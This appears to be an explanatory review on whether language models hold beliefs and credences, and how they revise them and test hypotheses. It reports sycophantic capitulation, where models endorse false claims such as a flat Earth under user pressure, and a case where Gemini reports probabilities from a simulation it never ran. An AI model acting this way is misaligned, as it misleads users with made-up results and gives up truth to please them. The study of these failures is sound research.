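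Suppose Claude plans to end a line with "rabbit", and the provider switches models after the words "His hunger". The new model would receive the words without the plan, and might end the line with "habit" instead. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that such a conversation contains two minds in succession, which favours the instance over the thread. Moving to another server running the same model is less disruptive, because the network can recompute almost exactly the same results from the transcript. Switching models probably matters less for beliefs than for plans, because a new model that reads the report about Seville will most likely form the same belief as the old one did.

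### One persona or many conversations

Instances can be inconsistent too. Congdon objects that a single prompt telling a model to act as a villain immediately inverts its quasi-beliefs, and asks whether the user is then talking to someone else. Beckmann and Butlin propose two further candidates that could handle such cases. Both rely on personas, by which they mean stable profiles of beliefs, values and traits that recur across conversations, rather than any role a model can play. The helpful assistant is one such persona. Another is an "evil" persona, which researchers found by accident when a model they had trained to write insecure code began giving malicious answers on unrelated subjects. A third may be "Aura", Chalmers's name for the seemingly conscious companions that some users report bringing out over long conversations.

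In a small experiment, Beckmann and Butlin gave the open model Qwen 3 32B a conversation in which it had drifted into the Aura persona. Asked ten times who it was, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time. They then shifted the stored results for the model's own earlier turns by about 15% along a direction that separates the assistant from other characters. After this change, it called itself a "language model" every time. The text of the conversation was the same in both cases, so the persona must persist at least partly through these stored results. Beckmann and Butlin describe the finding as preliminary.

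On the instance-persona view, the believer is the part of an instance in which one persona is active. A conversation that drifts from the assistant persona to one called Aura therefore contains two believers. One difficulty for this view is that the second believer can draw on everything the first learned. Another is the case of Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose character changed radically after an iron rod went through his brain. Most people would say that Gage was still the same person, with a different personality.

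On the model-persona view, the believer is the machinery in the model that produces a given persona, wherever it is active. The assistant is therefore a single mind across all its conversations, and it believes both that Madrid is the capital and that Seville is. Beckmann and Butlin reply that people also believe different things at different times because they have had different experiences, and this mind has its experiences in parallel branches. The comparison is imperfect, because a person who changes her mind gives up the old belief, whereas the two branches share no information and so can't correct each other. The view also requires personas to be clearly separate from one another, and there is still little evidence that they are. Beckmann and Butlin don't choose between the instance view and the two persona views.

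Whose belief it is makes little practical difference for a fact like the capital of Spain when the conversation contains no news reports, because nearly every instance will give the same answer. It matters more when the answer depends on what a particular instance has read or written.

### Reasoning about the same case five times

Smolin and Wilder measured how much instances of one model agree with each other. They used Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 in the same three domains as their main prediction study. For 30 cases per domain, they had each model write five separate passages of reasoning per case, for example about how likely a player was to be the werewolf, without asking for a number. Then, from the end of each passage, they sampled several answers to a question about the probability, which gave 25 answers per case. Because the passages differ, each one creates a different instance.

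If the passages made no difference, answers that followed the same passage would be no more alike than answers that followed different ones. The intraclass correlation measures how much more alike they are:

ICC = V_between / (V_between + V_within)

V_between is the variance between passages, and V_within is the variance among answers that follow the same passage. If the average answer varies from passage to passage with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and answers after a single passage also have a standard deviation of 10 points, the ICC is 100/(100 + 100), or 0.5. Smolin and Wilder typically found values around 0.5, so the passage accounted for roughly half of the variation in the probabilities a model gave for the same case.

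They also repeated their prediction test, inferring the credence from answers given after one passage and using it to predict answers given after another. The predictions were still clearly better than chance, though they were usually better, sometimes substantially, when both sets of answers followed the same passage. The weights therefore produce a tendency to judge a case one way, and the reasoning moves each instance away from it. It seems natural to say that the instance has the credence, and that the model is disposed to produce instances with roughly that credence.

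The other half of the variation is a problem for this proposal, because it arises among answers that start from exactly the same text. Even a single instance therefore has no precise credence that it reports every time. People asked twice for a probability would also vary, though they might remember their first answer. Neither of the two models was among the strongest in the main study, and the strongest models' answers may vary less.

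### How firm a belief has to be

Smith and colleagues think language models' beliefs are much less stable than those of people or animals, and depend much more on context. When they told Google's Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to get a different answer from it. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect. They think the first instruction may have changed what the model believed about itself.

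A state can change easily and still be a belief. Someone who believes that a friend lives in Germany will usually drop the belief as soon as another friend mentions that she has moved. The instance that read about the move to Seville also responded as a believer should. Changes for no reason, or for reasons unrelated to whether the proposition is true, would count against calling the state a belief. People also hold on to some beliefs even when they lose the argument.

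The philosopher W. V. Quine compared a person's beliefs to a web that touches experience only at its edges. A belief about a friend in Germany is near the edge, and giving it up would change little else. Arithmetic is near the centre, because without it we would have to revise everything that involves counting or measuring. Quine thought that we could in principle revise any belief, but that we sensibly start with those that require the fewest other changes. A person can be very certain of a belief that isn't central, such as one about the colour of a neighbour's front door.

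Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that some certainties are not open to ordinary doubt. He compared them to the hinges that must stay in place for a door to turn. "I have hands" is the usual example. Someone who seriously doubted it could not settle the matter by looking, because they would have as much reason to doubt their eyes as their hands. For Wittgenstein, such certainties don't rest on evidence, because they help determine what counts as evidence.

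### Talking models out of the obvious

In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tested whether language models protect any beliefs in this way. They chose five propositions: that the Earth is round, that the Moon landings happened, that evolution is true, that 2 + 2 = 4, and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. They regarded arithmetic as a hinge in the strict sense and the claim about Madrid as the least central. They tested eight models available in October 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, and eight successors in February 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.

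Each conversation began with a false claim, such as that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, which the model rejected. The researchers then pressured the model without offering any evidence for the claim. They used social pressure and general sceptical arguments about whether a language model can know anything. They counted a model as giving way if it endorsed the false claim or openly suspended judgement, but not if it only admitted to being less than certain.

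All the models gave way at some point, and the researchers found ways to dislodge each of the five propositions. The older models typically took three to eight turns. Some newer models resisted the social pressure, pointed out what was wrong with it, or refused to continue, but eventually yielded to the sceptical arguments. Sokol and colleagues take this as evidence that none of the five was a core belief for these models under the conditions they tested. A system for which 2 + 2 = 4 was a hinge would keep it and reject the argument, even if it couldn't find the flaw.

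The results don't measure how often models give way. Each model had five conversations about each proposition, and giving way in any one of them counted as a failure. A model that gave way in only a fifth of conversations would have a 67% chance of doing so at least once in five independent conversations (1 − 0.8⁵). The study also didn't compare these propositions with peripheral facts, so the models might hold to arithmetic more firmly than to trivia and still fail.

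A rival explanation is that the models were being polite or playing a role. Post-training rewards agreeable answers, so a model may agree with an insistent user without believing the claim. The researchers told the models not to agree just for the sake of argument, and excluded answers that were openly hypothetical, but they acknowledge that a model could play along without saying so. After accepting that the Earth is flat, GPT-4o described how ships and sunsets would look if it were. The new belief may have spread to related ones, or the model may have been telling a story.

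Politeness explains the older models, which yielded to social pressure, better than the newer ones, which resisted it but yielded to arguments. But people also concede sceptical arguments without changing their beliefs. David Hume reported that his sceptical conclusions seemed ridiculous after dinner and a few hours of backgammon. A student who admits in a seminar that she can't prove she has hands will still pick up her bag when she leaves. The equivalent test for a model would be to ask it to plan a visit to the Spanish parliament after it has given way about Madrid.

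Whether a belief has changed under pressure also depends on who the believer is. If the pressure pushes a conversation into another persona, then on the instance-persona view nobody has given up a belief, because one believer has replaced another.

Sokol and colleagues did not test people, but they predict that people would more often concede the argument and keep the belief. Research on conformity gives some reason for caution. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, participants had to say which of three lines matched a fourth, after several actors had unanimously given an obviously wrong answer. About a third of participants' answers in these rounds followed the group, and about three quarters of participants went along at least once, so most would have failed a test that counts a single lapse. Many said afterwards that they had known the group was wrong, and conformity fell sharply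 when participants could write their answers privately, so their answers had changed much more than their beliefs. The comparison is loose, because a line's length is hardly a core belief and other people's reports of what they see are a kind of evidence.

### Unfamiliar company

Models can also change their answers when nobody is pressing them to. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) asked 21 open models whether statements such as "The city of Surat is located in India" were true, false or neither. They then asked again after a list of 100 other statements that had no bearing on the answers. Some lists contained statements from fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", and others contained statements about invented places, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in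 Jamoates".

After the fictional list, the typical model no longer accepted as true 27% of the true statements about cities that it had accepted before, compared with just over half after the lists of invented places. The gap was similar for word definitions and smaller for medical facts. The statements that models stopped accepting were often obscure, technical or ambiguous, such as "Lima is in the United States", which is true of the Lima in Ohio. Dies and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar material makes models' judgements less stable than familiar material does.

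Politeness explains these results poorly, but the models may not have stopped believing the statements either. They had to pick one of three letters, and "neither true nor false" counted as abandoning the statement. After a hundred sentences about places that don't exist, a model might choose that option because it seems to be the expected answer.

Dies and colleagues also trained probes to separate true statements from all others, then retrained them with the fictional or invented statements labelled as true. Fewer than 8% of the true statements changed classification. The models had not read the lists in this part of the study, and only the labels used to train the probes had changed, so the result does not show that the models' inner states stayed the same while their answers changed. Testing this would require recording the activations after the model has read the list. Sokol and colleagues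 suggest a similar measurement at the moment when a model accepts a false claim, which could show whether it still represents Madrid as Spain's capital while agreeing that the capital is Barcelona.

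## Degrees of belief and revising them on evidence

A belief responds properly to evidence if it changes when relevant evidence arrives, changes by about as much as the evidence warrants, and otherwise stays the same. Credible reports that Spain has moved its capital to Seville should change a person's belief that the capital is Madrid, but a stranger merely insisting that it is Barcelona should not. The models that changed their answers when challenged sceptically, or after a hundred irrelevant sentences, should have kept them. Whether models revise correctly when they do get evidence is a separate question, and answering it requires a standard of correct revision. Logicians have developed one for plain beliefs, and probability theory provides one for credences.

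### Revising a set of beliefs

The main logical theory is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences that can change in three ways. Expansion adds a sentence and removes nothing. Contraction removes a sentence. Revision adds a sentence and removes whatever conflicts with it.

Suppose a woman believes three things about Spain:

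1. The Spanish parliament sits in Madrid.
2. If the Spanish parliament sits in Madrid, then Madrid is the capital.
3. Madrid is the capital.

She then learns from a reliable source that Madrid is not the capital. If she simply added this to the set, she would contradict herself. Crossing out the third sentence is not enough, because it follows from the other two, so she also has to give up one of those. AGM requires her to change as little as possible, which here means that she keeps the other. Only then does she add what she has learned. In symbols, revising a set K by a sentence p is

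K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

where ÷ is contraction, + is expansion and ¬p is the negation of p.

Which sentence she gives up depends on how entrenched each one is, meaning how much she would lose by dropping it. Gärdenfors thought that people should usually keep general laws over single facts because laws explain more. Here she might reasonably give up the general law, since she may have watched a debate in the Madrid parliament last week, and the Dutch parliament sits in The Hague although the capital is Amsterdam. If she keeps the law instead, she has to conclude that the parliament isn't in Madrid either.

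Minimal change is hard to define. Under AGM's recovery principle, someone who gives up a belief and then regains it also regains every belief lost with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) gives a counterexample. A reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then finds out that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any children. Later he learns from a reliable source that she did have a child. Recovery would restore his beliefs in both the son and the daughter, although his only reason for them was the novel.

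Truth-maintenance systems, which Jon Doyle developed in 1979, avoid this mistake by storing the reasons for each belief. Such a program would record that its beliefs about the son and the daughter depend on the book. If it stopped trusting the book, it would drop both beliefs, and it would not restore them if another source reported a child.

AGM idealises belief in two ways that matter for machines. Its belief sets contain every logical consequence of their members, which no person's beliefs do. The philosopher Isaac Levi therefore took the set to contain what someone is committed to believing, rather than what they believe. Revision also always adds the new sentence to the set. A chatbot would satisfy the theory if it accepted that Barcelona was the capital of Spain because a user insisted, then adjusted its other beliefs to be consistent with that. A believer needs degrees of belief to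 decide how far to trust a source.

### Bayes' rule

Someone walking to a restaurant on a public holiday has a credence of 0.3 that it is open. From the corner she sees that the lights are on. She thinks there is a 0.8 chance of seeing lights if the restaurant is open and a 0.2 chance if it is closed. These two numbers are called likelihoods, her credence before seeing the lights is the prior, and her credence afterwards is the posterior. Bayes' rule gives the posterior:

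P(open | lights) = (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

If the windows had been dark, the same calculation would have given 0.06/0.62, or about 0.10.

The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of the likelihoods, which here is four to one. If a stranger would insist on Barcelona whether or not it was the capital, the ratio is one to one and the stranger's answer leaves the credence unchanged. The rule also cannot raise a credence of zero, so if the woman had been certain that the restaurant was closed, no number of lit windows would have changed her mind.

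In 1926 Frank Ramsey put forward the Dutch book argument, which uses betting to argue that credences should obey the laws of probability. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 that the restaurant is open and 0.5 that it is closed. She would then consider 60 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it is open, and 50 cents a fair price for one that pays a dollar if it is closed. If she buys both, she pays $1.10 and gets back exactly $1, whatever happens. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book, and one can be constructed against anyone whose credences break the laws of probability. She could refuse to bet, but she would still value the same dollar differently depending on how someone describes it, which is a fault even if nobody exploits it.

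A related condition concerns future credences. If the woman were sure that she would be more confident in a minute, she should be more confident already. Before she reaches the corner, she gives a probability of 0.38 to seeing lights and 0.62 to seeing dark windows, so her expected future credence is

0.38 × 0.63 + 0.62 × 0.10 ≈ 0.30

which is her present one. This is the martingale condition. Evidence may move a credence a long way, but its direction should not be predictable in advance.

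### Coherence within and between conversations

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, looked for Dutch books in the probabilities that three models gave to future events. They tested three rules, using ten sets of questions for each. The rules were that the probabilities of an event and its negation should add up to 1, that a claim should not be more probable than one it entails, and that two wordings of the same question should get the same answer.

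When each question came in a separate conversation, almost every model broke each rule in more than half of the sets. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, gave a Democrat a 50% chance of winning the 2028 US presidential election and anyone else a 55% chance. It gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of Donbas at the end of October 2026, but an 80% chance that Russia would control at least 75%. When the questions in a set came in the same conversation, Gemini broke the rules in three of the 30 sets and the open model Gemma 4 31B in one.

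The test counts even the smallest deviation, and the models' answers were partly random, so a model would fail if its answers varied by a point or two around a steady credence. One pair of questions also treats courts "blocking" postal-ballot restrictions as the same event as "striking them down", although a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down. Gemini's answers about Donbas are too far apart for either of these to explain. Within a conversation, however, a model can subtract its earlier answer of 50% from 100. The contrast fits the view that a credence belongs to an instance, while the weights produce only a tendency towards it.

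### Exact posteriors for invented proteins

Filbry and colleagues then tested updating in two environments. In 20 Questions, a model tried to identify an animal from the answers to yes-or-no questions. After each answer, it rated how well each animal on a growing list of candidates fitted all the answers so far, and the researchers scaled the ratings to add up to 1. Nobody knows exactly how likely a "yes" to "Does it swim?" is for a tiger, so the researchers asked the model to estimate such likelihoods. They applied Bayes' rule to these estimates and compared the result with the model's ratings. The test therefore measures whether a model's ratings are consistent with its own likelihood estimates, even if those estimates are inaccurate.

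The other environment, ProteinWorld, has correct answers. Each world contains eight invented classes of protein and six experiments, so a model can't rely on knowledge from training. The model received the prior, the results so far, and a full mathematical description of how the proteins' properties affect the results. It then had to give the probability of each class. A formula gives the exact posterior in the simple version. In the hard version, the properties depend on one another in complicated ways, and the posterior can only be approximated, for example by simulation.

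Without written reasoning, none of the five models tested updated accurately in either environment. On average, their final probability for the right answer was more than 30 percentage points below that of an ideal Bayesian agent. The ideal agent also chose its own questions and experiments, so part of the gap may come from the models choosing worse ones.

A smaller example with four proteins shows the typical error. All four started with equal probability, and an experiment then measured one property as −1.4657. The likelihood of this reading was 0.354 for Xylocorein, 0.012 for Nebulase and almost zero for the other two, so the posterior for Xylocorein is 0.354/(0.354 + 0.012), or 0.967. Without reasoning, Gemma 4 31B picked the right protein but gave it a probability of only 0.643. With reasoning on, it wrote out the calculation and answered 0.967.

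Three of the models had a reasoning mode, and turning it on brought them close to the exact posterior in simple ProteinWorld regardless of the number of experiments. Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal agent there, and in 20 Questions its updates were mostly consistent for up to ten questions. The remaining errors in ProteinWorld were arithmetic mistakes or cases where a model ran out of tokens before finishing. Models also often rechecked a correct answer for thousands of tokens.

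Reasoning was not enough for the hard version. The table shows the probabilities Gemini 2.5 Pro gave in one example after two experiments, next to a reference that the researchers computed by simulation. Values are rounded to the nearest percentage point.

| Protein | Reasoning only | Reasoning, with an instruction not to simulate | Reasoning and code | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 10% | 55% | 37% | 36% |
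| Glycorectin | 1% | 45% | 21% | 22% |
| Luminase | 4% | 0% | 15% | 16% |
| Somatoplexin | 85% | 0% | 27% | 26% |

When it could only reason, Gemini correctly worked out that it needed a simulation, but it could not run one and made up the results. When the researchers told it not to simulate, it reasoned from the proteins' average properties and ruled out two proteins that together had a 42% chance of including the right one. Later experiments could not have corrected this, because under Bayes' rule a probability of zero stays at zero. When it could run code, Gemini wrote a program that drew a million samples for each protein, and its answers came within 1.5 percentage points of the reference. With code, it performed as well as the ideal agent over all the hard runs.

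Following Bayes' rule doesn't guarantee good answers. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways for models to take in evidence and measured how far each departed from a Bayesian update. According to Filbry and colleagues, the benchmark was the product of priors and likelihoods that the models themselves had supplied for four fixed hypotheses. Some methods were nearly Bayesian, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb, and these often did better on the task. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is wrong. If the restaurant's lights are on a timer, for example, someone who carefully updates from 0.3 to 0.63 will do worse than someone who has learned to ignore the lights. ProteinWorld avoids this problem by supplying the correct likelihoods, which are rarely available for real evidence.

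### Changes of credence without new evidence

Other researchers have used the martingale condition to test models on questions that have no known posterior. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, gave six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, forecasting questions, contested opinions from an internet forum, and decisions about whether to accept academic papers. A separate model read their written reasoning and scored the belief it expressed at each step from 0 to 1. The researchers then fitted a line to the changes:

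change in belief = M × starting belief + constant

If updates are unpredictable, M should be zero. It was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions, so the models tended to move further towards whatever they had favoured at the start. M averaged 0.037 for forecasts and 0.103 for contested opinions. With an M of 0.1, a belief that starts at 0.8 gains 0.06 more in each step than one that starts at 0.2.

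Random errors in scoring the starting belief can't explain this, because they would push M below zero. The added confidence was at least partly unjustified, since forecasts tended to be less accurate when M was further from zero. So it can't come entirely from a model favouring an answer from the start and wording its first sentences more cautiously.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, avoided the scoring problem by reading the probabilities directly from the model. They had Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in a single text, so that each answer could depend on the earlier ones. The model's own answers give it no new information about the question, so although the probabilities may change within a single run, their average over many runs should stay the same from the first answer to the last. Instead, the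 average drifted for about five answers and then settled.

When the researchers put five answers from separate runs into the prompt, most of the drift disappeared. They suggest that the model can infer how uncertain it is from a list of past answers. If so, the model doesn't have a settled credence when it first gets the question, and acquires one partly by seeing its own answers. A stable average is necessary but not sufficient for the martingale condition.

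### Updating over a long game

In long interactions, models can also respond too little to evidence. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) studied three open models, the largest being Llama 3.1 70B, in games with hidden information. In the simplest game, the model repeatedly chose between two actions against an opponent of one of two types, which differed in how often they played each action. The other games were The Chameleon, in which players try to find out who among them doesn't know a secret word, and a form of poker. The researchers trained probes to read the model's belief about the hidden fact from its activations, and also asked it directly. The probes were more accurate than the model's own statements in four of five comparisons.

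Updating was measured with a coefficient adapted from *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025). It correlates the changes in a model's beliefs with the changes that Bayes' rule requires, both in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). If one type of opponent plays action A 80% of the time and the other 20%, each A should add ln 4, or about 1.39, to the log odds that the opponent is the first type, whether A is played in round 2 or round 12.

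In the models, this correlation started high and then fell. For beliefs the probes read from the activations, it dropped below half its initial value by round 10 of the simple game and by turn 3 of the other two. Llama's updates in the simple game were about the right size early on and too small later. Probe errors may explain some of the fall in correlation, because near certainty a small error in probability is a large error in log odds. But these errors alone would not make the updates smaller on average.

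The activations also kept some evidence better than the rest. After 15 rounds, the opponent's first and most recent actions were the easiest to decode from them, and those in the middle were the hardest. Under Bayes' rule, the order doesn't matter, so eight As and four Bs support the same conclusion in any sequence.

### Working out a posterior and changing one's mind

A statistics student can use the prior and likelihoods in an exercise to calculate the probability that an imaginary patient has an imaginary disease, without changing any of her own beliefs. Gemma may have done the same when it calculated 0.967 for Xylocorein. The calculation shows that Gemma can apply Bayes' rule, but not that it had a credence about the protein that rose from 0.25 to 0.967. To be a revised credence, 0.967 would have to replace 0.25 in influencing what the model does next and serve as the prior for the next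 piece of evidence, even when nobody asks for a probability.

Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, looked for this kind of credence in a flight recommendation task. In each of five rounds, the model recommended one of three flights to a user with hidden preferences about price, departure time, duration and stops, then saw which flight the user preferred. The researchers compared two versions of Gemma 2 9B. One had learned to imitate the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, including the mistakes that assistant made while it was still uncertain. The other had learned from the flights that users preferred. The Bayes-trained version agreed with the ideal assistant 84% of the time and the other version 69%, with 33% expected by chance.

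Neither version had to state a probability, but probes could read an estimate of the user's preferences from the middle layers of both. The researchers then shifted the activations towards those typical of a different user, such as one who wants cheap flights. If a model relies on its estimate, its recommendation should change in exactly the cases where the ideal assistant's would. The Bayes-trained version got this right 77% of the time. The other version scored 52%, about what guessing would give, so it barely used its estimate. Putting the Bayes-trained version's estimates into the other version raised its score to only 61%, which suggests that the two also differed in how they turned an estimate into a recommendation.

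The Bayes-trained version thus has an estimate that changes with the evidence and influences its choices without anyone asking for a calculation. Its updates are less exact than those of a reasoning model in ProteinWorld, but there is more reason to regard them as changes in its own credence. However, the intervention worked only when it covered many tokens and several layers. In the upper layers, the estimate could still be read, but altering it no longer had any effect. Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that the model is not a genuine Bayesian decision maker.

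A model can change its mind by doing a calculation it was asked to do. Once a reasoning model has written "0.967", the number is part of its input, and everything the model writes afterwards can depend on that number. Smolin and Wilder inferred models' hidden credence from their answers and found that it shifted with the reasoning before those answers. People change their minds this way too, as when a doctor works out on paper what a test result means and then treats the patient differently. Researchers could check whether this has happened in ProteinWorld by letting the model finish its calculation and then asking it to make a decision about the protein, in a question that doesn't mention probabilities.

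### Whether the standard is too high

People don't meet these standards either. In the 1960s, the psychologist Ward Edwards told people about two bags of poker chips, one with 70% red and 30% blue and the other with the proportions reversed. Twelve draws from one of the bags, chosen at random, produced eight red chips and four blue. Most people put the probability that it was the mostly red bag between 0.7 and 0.8, but the correct answer is 0.97. Gemma's 0.643 for Xylocorein was a similar error in the same direction.

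In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) found that models systematically departed from the laws of probability in some of the same ways as people, and that their repeated judgements of an event varied in a similar pattern. *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (2026) reports that written reasoning makes models' beliefs develop in a strikingly human-like way as evidence accumulates.

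Perfect coherence makes more sense as a standard for judging how well someone believes than as a requirement for belief, since nobody would meet the requirement. A person who plays chess badly is still playing chess. Yamin and colleagues similarly allow that someone can truthfully hold beliefs that don't quite fit the laws of probability. But a system whose probabilities bore no relation to one another or to the evidence would not have credences, just as someone who moves the pieces at random isn't playing chess. The models are well above that minimum. Even Llama's late updates in the long games were mostly too small rather than random.

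How a believer handles an inconsistency also matters. Most people who notice that they have said 0.6 and 0.5 will change one of the numbers. Models largely avoid such inconsistencies when they can see their earlier answers, but they can't use an answer from one conversation to correct an answer in another. A person asked the same two questions a year apart might do no better. But the comparison with people doesn't excuse every failure. Someone who gives 0.643 instead of 0.967 has responded too weakly to the evidence, whereas Gemini based its 85% for Somatoplexin on a simulation that never ran.

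## Testing a hypothesis

A person or machine tests a hypothesis by treating it as uncertain, working out what would count against it, choosing an observation to check for that, and revising the hypothesis according to the result. The woman who saw lights on her way to a restaurant changed her credence that it was open, but she wasn't testing the idea, because she only happened to notice them. To test it, she would have had to go to the corner to check for dark windows, and change her mind if she found them. Filbry and colleagues found that reasoning models can often calculate the right posterior once they have the evidence, but that covers only the last of the four steps.

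### Falsification and information gain

In the 1930s the philosopher Karl Popper argued that scientists should try to refute their hypotheses instead of collecting support for them. No number of white swans can prove that all swans are white, but one black swan refutes it. Popper concluded that a hypothesis is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it, and that scientists should give it credit only for passing tests it could have failed.

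One observation rarely refutes a hypothesis by itself, because a prediction also depends on other assumptions. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and guessed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. They found that planet, Neptune, in 1846. Astronomers also guessed that an unknown planet caused an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but they never found one. Einstein's theory of gravity later explained the oddity.

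Popper's advice also doesn't settle which of several possible tests to run. One way to choose is to ask how much each test would reduce uncertainty. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the credence in each hypothesis. Two equally likely hypotheses have an entropy of 1 bit, and certainty has an entropy of 0. The expected information gain of a test is the present entropy minus the average entropy after the result:

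EIG = H(now) − Σ P(result) · H(after that result)

### The 2-4-6 task

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples and hearing whether those fitted too. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Participants tended to think of a narrower rule, such as even numbers rising by two, and to propose triples like 8, 10, 12, so they were always told yes because these fitted the real rule too.

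Suppose someone considers only two rules, "rises by two" and "any increasing triple", and thinks them equally likely. If she asks whether 8-10-12 fits the true rule, the answer must be yes because it fits both, so her credences stay at a half each and she gains 0 bits. If she asks about 1-2-3, which fits only the second rule, she will know which rule is true whatever the answer, so she gains 1 bit. Choosing a triple that breaks "rises by two" isn't enough by itself, because 3-2-1 breaks both rules and would also gain her 0 bits.

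Six of the 29 participants named the right rule at their first attempt, and 21 got there eventually. A test was confirming if the triple fitted the participant's current guess and disconfirming if it broke it. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ratio of disconfirming to confirming tests was 1.79 for the six who were right first time and 0.24 for those who were wrong.

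Psychologists came to call the preference for confirming tests confirmation bias. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued that much of it is better understood as a positive test strategy, which means trying cases where the hypothesis predicts a yes. Such tests can refute a hypothesis that is too broad. If the hidden rule were "rises by two" and someone guessed "any increasing triple", she could discover her mistake by trying 1-2-3, which fits her guess but would get a no. No triple outside her guess could show that it was wrong. Similarly, a man who thinks that all shellfish give him a rash can learn that only some do by eating mussels without getting one. But if his guess is too narrow, and he blames only prawns when he is allergic to all shellfish, eating more prawns will never correct him. Wason's rule was so broad that almost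 any first guess was too narrow, which made confirming tests look worse than they generally are.

### Eleven models look for a rule

Jhaveri and colleagues gave a version of the task to eleven models, counting three Qwen models twice because each was run with and without written reasoning. Every starting triple fitted four rules. In −9, 55, −71, for example, all the numbers are odd, the middle one is the largest, the signs are mixed, and at least one number is a multiple of 3. Each model played 80 episodes of up to 45 turns. In each turn it stated its current guess, proposed a triple and learned whether the triple fitted the hidden rule. An episode counted as a success if any guess was right.

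Without advice, every model ran more confirming than disconfirming tests, with ratios of disconfirming to confirming tests between 0.14 and 0.72. In this they were more like the people whose first answer was wrong than the six whose first answer was right. Success rates ranged from 6% for the smallest Qwen model without reasoning to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and models with higher ratios tended to succeed more often.

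The researchers then tried two kinds of advice that psychologists had designed for people. The first was to pick a property of the previous triple and propose a triple with the opposite property. The second was to look for two rules at once, one for "DAX" triples and one for "MED" triples, where MED is everything that isn't DAX. Among the six models that reasoned before answering, average success rose from 42% to 56%, and Gemini reached 78%. Among the five without reasoning, the first kind of advice helped a little and the second lowered the average. The experiment provides better evidence that the choice of tests matters than the correlation does. However, the advice also usually made the reasoning models write more, which may account for some of the gain.

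Reasoning itself had a different effect. The table shows the three Qwen models without advice.

| Model | Success without reasoning | Success with reasoning | Ratio without reasoning | Ratio with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 21% | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 34% | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 41% | 0.50 | 0.14 |

All three succeeded more often with reasoning, though they ran a smaller share of disconfirming tests. They probably thought of more candidate rules and inferred more from each answer. *Openhagen Worlds* (2026) is consistent with this. Two models ran similar numbers of experiments, but one succeeded 3.9 times as often, mostly because of what it inferred from comparable evidence.

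The ratio may also undercount good tests. Suppose a model that has seen −9, 55, −71 guesses "all odd" and proposes 1, 5, 7. The triple fits the guess, so it counts as a confirming test. But it breaks the other three rules, so a no would refute the guess and a yes would eliminate the other three. If the four rules are equally likely, the test would provide 0.81 bits of information on average. A model that reasons could pick such triples deliberately, which would lower its ratio even though its tests had improved.

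Jhaveri and colleagues also used the Blicket test, which developmental psychologists devised for children. Some objects are "blickets", and a machine switches on when the right combination of objects is on top of it. The player has to find out which objects are blickets and what rule the machine follows, such as whether it needs one blicket or all of them. Again, models that ran more disconfirming tests succeeded more often. With reasoning on, advice to think in opposites raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 57% to 86%. The researchers also trained Qwen models on tests the models had proposed in the number game when given this advice. The trained models did better on the Blicket test too, even without the advice, so what they had learned was not specific to number triples.

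### Guesses that are too narrow or too confident

*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) builds on Klayman and Ha's point with 100 games in which the first guess would usually be too narrow. A player might see "pocketed bat", "skimmer" and "tarsius glis", which are all vertebrates, when the rule is "animals". Proposing more vertebrates would never reveal that the rule is broader, but proposing three insects would. The best of 12 models, GPT-5.2-Chat, found the rule within 20 turns in 75% of games, and the best model without reasoning did so in 41%. Confirming tests made up 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests and between 66% and 82% of those by models without reasoning. Across the 12 models, those with a higher share of confirming tests tended to find the rule less often (a rank correlation of −0.78).

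Bertolazzi and colleagues also compared each guess with the hidden rule. For nearly all the models, the guess was too narrow in more than half of the turns, so they did need disconfirming tests. But a model also needs better guesses if it is considering the wrong kind of rule. In 92% of the games that GPT-5.2-Chat lost, it had at some point considered a rule about spelling, such as that all the words begin with the same letter.

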